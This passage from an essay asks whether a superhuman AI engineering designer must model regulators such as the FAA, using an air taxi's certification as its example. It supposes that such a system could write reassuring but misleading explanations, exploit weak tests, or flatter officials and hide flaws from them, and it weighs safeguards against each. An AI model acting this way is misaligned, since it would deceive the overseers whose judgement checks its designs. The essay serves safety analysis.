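5. Superhuman design of novel products therefore requires a model of the regulator.

This argument is a reconstruction, not the published position of any author discussed so far. Kumar and Garrabrant's doubts about usefulness in *Thoughts on Human Models* lend it some support, but they concern users' wishes, not officials' decisions. The closest to an opposing view is K. Eric Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It proposes an engineering system with separate parts for talking to people and for designing, but it doesn't discuss regulators either.

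### Novelty inside existing categories

Engineers can improve a product a great deal within existing rules. A stronger aluminium alloy or a new drug for a common disease would go through tests that already exist. A system that cut an airliner's fuel use by a tenth with familiar materials would be worth a lot to airlines, even if it proposed only things the FAA had seen before.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the value of better design lies outside existing codes. The six cases can't be used to estimate it, because they are unusually novel. What counts as outside the codes also changes, as it did when the FAA published standard criteria for air taxis.

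Even a system that designs only conventional products within existing rules would need to know what those rules are for. Human engineers seldom look for gaps like the one the FAA found in its crash rules for the 787. A system that tries millions of variations to save weight would find such gaps by accident, because removing strength that no rule requires makes the design lighter.

### Who has to obtain the approval

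An aircraft, a tower or a medicine is of little use until a regulator approves it, and OceanGate got around this only by avoiding review. But the designer doesn't have to be the one who wins approval, since companies already divide the work. Ascent's architect met the commissioner and the fire officials, while structural engineers worked out how thick the columns had to be, and the columns' strength didn't depend on who presented them to the city.

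The argument therefore also needs the premise that people can't translate what they learn from a regulator into terms a purely technical system can use. Kumar and Garrabrant expected this kind of translation to be difficult.

Drexler was more hopeful. He proposed starting with the smallest program that can still learn, which would know almost nothing about the world, and teaching each copy one speciality. His engineering system would combine several of these specialists:

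1. A conversational program discusses the requirements with the users, in words and sketches.
2. A second program turns the result into a "formal, essentially physical description of the engineering task".
3. The design core works from that description. It generates candidate designs, tests them in simulation and scores them.
4. An explanation program translates the results back for the users. It can also report requirements that are ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible to satisfy.

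A company could include its certification staff among the users in this arrangement. They would talk to the FAA, and the design core would receive only physical requirements. The conversational program would still need knowledge of its users, so this confines knowledge of people to one place without eliminating it. That program could still describe a wing misleadingly, even though it can't design a subtly flawed one.

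### What counts as modelling a regulator

Approval does depend on purpose, evidence and practice, though in the six cases practice mostly affected dates and paperwork.

A designer can safely ignore the institutional origin of some requirements. The FAA first proposed a test of 1,300 pitch changes for Joby's propellers, then raised the number to 1,500 to match its ordinary propeller rule. Nobody could have worked out 1,500 from the physics of the propeller, but a designer who has the number can design to it.

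The claim that reasoning about all this means modelling the regulator runs different things together. A purpose can take the form of a hazard and a limit:

harm(design, c) ≤ L, for every condition c in the set C

Here C is the set of conditions the product must survive, harm is a measurable quantity such as the force on a passenger, and L is the maximum acceptable harm. An official may have chosen L, but the formula has no term for the official. Once the two sides have agreed on what evidence to accept, that standard can take a similar form, in which the design passes if the reading from a specified test stays below a specified figure.

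A model of the regulator predicts whether officials will approve a design, based on the design and the documents submitted with it. Adding a reassuring chart to those documents can change the prediction without changing the force on the passenger.

The formula leaves out the work people would have to do to turn words such as "reasonable" into numbers and to think of everything that belongs in C.

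### The emergency landing, put in two ways

The FAA requires Joby's aircraft to be able to make a controlled emergency landing when it can no longer produce enough thrust to keep flying safely. The wording is fairly general, but most of the requirement can be stated in physical terms.

| Wording of the requirement | A physical version | What people would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| "can no longer provide the commanded power or thrust" | Start from every height and speed in normal flight, with too little thrust, whatever the cause | Whether any brief moments, such as a low hover, are exempt |
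| "choose the direction and area of touchdown" | The aircraft can reach more than one patch of ground of a given size | How large and how far apart the patches must be |
| "reasonably protecting occupants from serious injury" | The force at each seat stays below an injury limit | The limit, and how to measure it |
| "some damage to the aircraft may be acceptable" | The structure may bend or break if people can still get out | How quickly they must be able to get out |
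| "gliding or autorotation, or an equivalent means" | Any mechanism that meets the other conditions | Whether the FAA agrees that a particular mechanism is equivalent |

The agency itself moved partway towards the physical version. When it revised the definition, it changed where the word "pilot" appears in the sentence to focus on what the aircraft can do. It also explained that damage is acceptable as long as the occupants are protected well enough to get out.

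A restricted design system could accomplish a lot using the middle column. While its wing is carrying it, an aircraft in still air can glide a distance equal to its height times its glide ratio. With an assumed ratio of 10, an aircraft at 1,000 feet could reach ground almost two miles away.

Hovering is much harder, because the wing provides no lift. If all thrust disappears, the aircraft falls, and without air resistance its speed at the ground is √(2gh), where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. After a fall of only 14 feet, it would hit at 30 feet per second, the highest descent speed in the 787's crash condition. If the landing gear and seats then bring the occupants to rest over a distance d, the average deceleration is:

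h / d, in multiples of gravity

With one foot of stopping distance, a 14-foot fall produces an average of 14 g and a 100-foot fall produces 100 g. No practical landing gear would make the 100-foot fall survivable. The system would have to look for other solutions, such as separate battery packs that are very unlikely to fail together, or a take-off path that spends less time at low speed near the ground. It could compare thousands of these options without any information about the FAA.

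Joby would also need to know what the FAA will accept as meeting this requirement. A helicopter pilot who loses power at certain low heights and speeds has no time to set up an autorotation. Since the requirement stands in for autorotation, Joby could argue that a similar gap is acceptable if it is no worse than a helicopter's, but the wording makes no exception for such a gap. Joby would also need to know whether a simulation is enough or the FAA would require flights with the power off.

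A restricted system could help with this only indirectly. It could use the same method to calculate the dangerous range of heights and speeds for the air taxi and for several helicopters, and people could take the comparison to the agency. It couldn't predict whether an official would find the comparison fair. A system with a model of the officials might predict their objection and prepare a better answer, or it might write a summary that made them unlikely to notice the gap.

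Regulatory acceptance sometimes depends on what the aircraft can physically do. One commenter asked whether an ordinary forward landing would count. The FAA replied that it might, if the aircraft could make a controlled emergency landing in that configuration.

People who carry messages between the system and the agency will lose some of the meaning. An official might say that low hovering worries her, and the company's engineer might pass this on as a stricter limit on the force at each seat. If she was thinking of a crowd underneath, the system will spend a month protecting passengers instead of the people below. Errors also add up. If people translate each exchange correctly 97 percent of the time, the chance of 20 exchanges without an error is only 54 percent (0.97²⁰). A second person who independently caught nine errors in ten would raise that to 94 percent. These rates are invented,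 but the check would cost much less than building the wrong prototype.

### Negotiation as part of designing

Someone who has taken a product through certification might object that negotiation is part of design, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as happening alongside design. The talks repeatedly change the product, the two sides discover unstated assumptions by talking, and the system learns something from each new request about the institution that made it.

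The public record of Joby's certification shows the criteria changing in discussion. It doesn't show how often the aircraft changed, because the company and the FAA settle the details in issue papers. Several of the changes to the criteria were about physics:

- Commenters asked the FAA to cover whirl flutter, a vibration in which a spinning propeller and its mounting shake each other harder and harder. The agency agreed about the danger but avoided the term, in case it limited the requirement to the kind known from ordinary airplanes. It wrote a broader rule against such instabilities.
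- Commenters pointed out that propellers that tilt in flight may put unusual loads on the structure. The FAA added the transition between vertical and forward flight to the conditions Joby must analyse.
- One proposed requirement on loss of control would have called for a hazardous flight test, which the agency had not intended. It changed the wording.

A restricted system could plausibly have found the first two problems by simulation. It could also look for other unstated assumptions by listing the properties all approved products share, picking out those no rule requires, and changing them one at a time to see whether the simulated harm increases. For airliner wings, this method might have shown that fire protection depended on how well aluminium conducts heat.

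The method works only if the simulator includes the relevant effect. A simulator built on the belief that only overcharging could send the 787's battery into thermal runaway would have confirmed that belief. The method would also miss assumptions about people, such as that a driver will notice a child in the road, unless the simulation included people.

Some of the regulator's intent appears only in its replies to comments. The criteria require Joby to use service history when it sets the loads for its structure, but commenters pointed out that a new aircraft has none. The FAA replied that the history should come from helicopters and small airplanes, and did not change the wording. An engineer who gave a design system only the criteria would leave out the explanation needed to understand this requirement.

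Repeated changes are less of a problem in principle, because people can revise the specification after each round of talks. They can also reduce the number of rounds by asking the system for several designs at once. It might offer a light aircraft with a large hover gap and two heavier ones with smaller gaps, and people could find out which the agency preferred.

How the company scores the designs matters more than the number of rounds. For example, one design might be worth 10 units if the FAA approves it and have a 50 percent chance of approval, while another is worth 8 and has an 80 percent chance. If the score is value multiplied by the chance of approval, the second design wins by 6.4 to 5. But the system could also raise the first design's score to 9 by finding a presentation that the FAA would approve 90 percent of the time. If the score is only the value *if approved*, the first design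 wins and presentation has no effect. The system then has no built-in incentive to persuade anyone, but it will produce more designs that the FAA rejects, and the company's staff will have to supply the missing constraints.

The worry about what requests reveal is the hardest to answer. A system that received every revision of a specification could detect that someone keeps asking for wider margins and prefers figures from the helicopter rules. Drexler conceded that in some fields the tasks may carry significant information about the outside world. He proposed restarting the system from the same saved state for each task so that this information doesn't build up.

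Restarting works less well in a negotiation, because a fresh copy may propose a design the FAA has already rejected. People can partly solve this by giving the copy the current limits without the history. For example, "touchdown speed below 25 feet per second" reveals less than an account of how the FAA rejected 30 feet per second.

Drexler's design also has a catalogue of earlier solutions, which lets the system build on its own work. He would select entries for novelty and performance. If a company instead kept only approved designs, the catalogue would come to reflect the regulator's preferences.

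None of these precautions has been tested in a real certification. Drexler warned that safe specialists could add up to an unsafe system, and FHI, which published his report, said the range of safe applications "remains an open question". The six cases show that people can carry much of the knowledge that passes between designers and regulators. But the designers in those cases were also people, and could guess the intent behind a badly worded request.

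### When the regulator can't follow the design

A superhuman designer might produce something that no engineer at the agency understands. The essay *Search versus design* helps explain why this is more likely with machines. Human designers alternate between building a thing and dividing it into parts they can explain, so they end up with subsystems "paired with helpful stories". A program that searches through candidates and keeps the best scorers may produce no stories. An application for approval consists largely of such stories, for example that one part of the wing will carry the load if another breaks.

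If the system writes the explanation of the design itself, it needs some information about the reader. That might be only what an aerospace engineer learns in training, which is a model of a profession rather than of an official. The larger risk is that its builders will reward it whenever readers feel convinced, which would teach it what convinces people. They could instead ask readers to use the explanation to predict how the design will behave in tests they haven't seen, since a false but reassuring explanation should lead to wrong predictions.

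A company could instead offer evidence strong enough that the regulator needs no persuading. Tests can provide it, but not for very low failure rates. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a company would need about 3 billion hours of use without one (−ln 0.05 ≈ 3). A fleet of 1,000 air taxis, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would take 3,000 years to fly that long. For a target of one failure in a million hours, the same fleet would need three years.

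Engineers reach the strictest targets by multiplying failure rates. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰). The multiplication is valid only if nothing can disable both at once, and an examiner can't confirm that without understanding how the design works.

A mathematical proof avoids some of this difficulty. A computer can check every step of a proof that no human could follow, and persuasive writing doesn't affect the result. But the proof applies to a description of the aircraft, so if the description omits a way the battery can fail, the aircraft can be unsafe even though the proof is correct.

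A regulator can also require protection that works whatever goes wrong. The emergency-landing requirement is an example. An examiner who couldn't follow the software that controls Joby's six engines could still check whether the aircraft lands safely when that software fails. Boeing's steel battery enclosure provides similar protection. This is probably the most practical way to approve a design that officials only partly understand, but it adds weight and cost. It also requires a safe state to fall back on, which a gene edit lacks because doctors can't reverse it.

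Where no such protection exists, an agency could reasonably insist on a simpler design that its staff can understand, even if it performs somewhat worse. How much worse depends on whether explainable design can compete with search, which *Search versus design* raises as a research question.

### Degrees of modelling

Kumar and Garrabrant treat modelling people as close to a yes-or-no choice. They think developers should do it very well if it is a good idea and not at all if it is a bad one. But knowledge of a regulator is easier to divide into separate parts.

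| What the system knows | Example for an air taxi | What it adds | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published purposes | People must survive a landing without power | Sensible designs where the rules are silent | Mostly ordinary engineering mistakes |
| Evidence standards | The tests the FAA accepts and the results it requires | Designs that a company can prove safe | Designs that fit the tests and fail elsewhere |
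| Institutional habits | The FAA likes to reuse figures from older rules | Better guesses about timing and unsettled requirements | Submissions worded or timed to escape scrutiny |
| Named officials | Who will review the landing analysis, and what reassures that person | An easier meeting, and occasionally a decisive one | Flattery, pressure, or a flaw hidden from the person most likely to find it |

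Knowing the purposes of the rules and the standards of evidence provides most of the help with design. Knowing the purposes adds little danger. Knowing the evidence standards adds some, because a system can exploit a weak test without knowing anything about psychology. Examiners can limit this danger by keeping some test conditions secret. If a flaw appears in a fifth of all possible conditions, ten randomly chosen secret tests would miss it about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰).

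Knowledge of an agency's habits is less useful than it seems. Air taxi developers employed staff to understand the FAA, but the agency still surprised them when it changed its certification route in 2022. The company uniQure relied on an understanding with the FDA that the agency abandoned and later restored. A more capable system might predict better, but no system could have found out in 2003 under what conditions the NRC would accept a reactor without a leak-tight building, because the commissioners hadn't decided. Companies can also ask regulators in writing, which leaves a record that others can inspect, such as the NRC staff's letter to NuScale.

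Knowledge of individual officials is the most dangerous kind for an AI system to have, and it goes out of date quickly. Milwaukee's commissioner left eight months after Ascent's architect first met him. His support had mattered, but the architect won it by asking for a meeting. An AI system that could predict which arguments would persuade a particular official would help the company a little in winning such support, but it would weaken the official's judgement as a check on every later design.

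It is therefore sensible to limit the system's model of the regulator to rules and evidence standards, and to have people handle the rest. The limit will be imperfect, because a capable system can infer some of an agency's habits from its rules. Information about particular officials is easier to exclude, although even the published criteria for Joby's aircraft give an FAA employee's name and telephone number on the first page. Deleting those details is simpler than separating the technical reasons from the arguments between people in the agency's replies to commenters.
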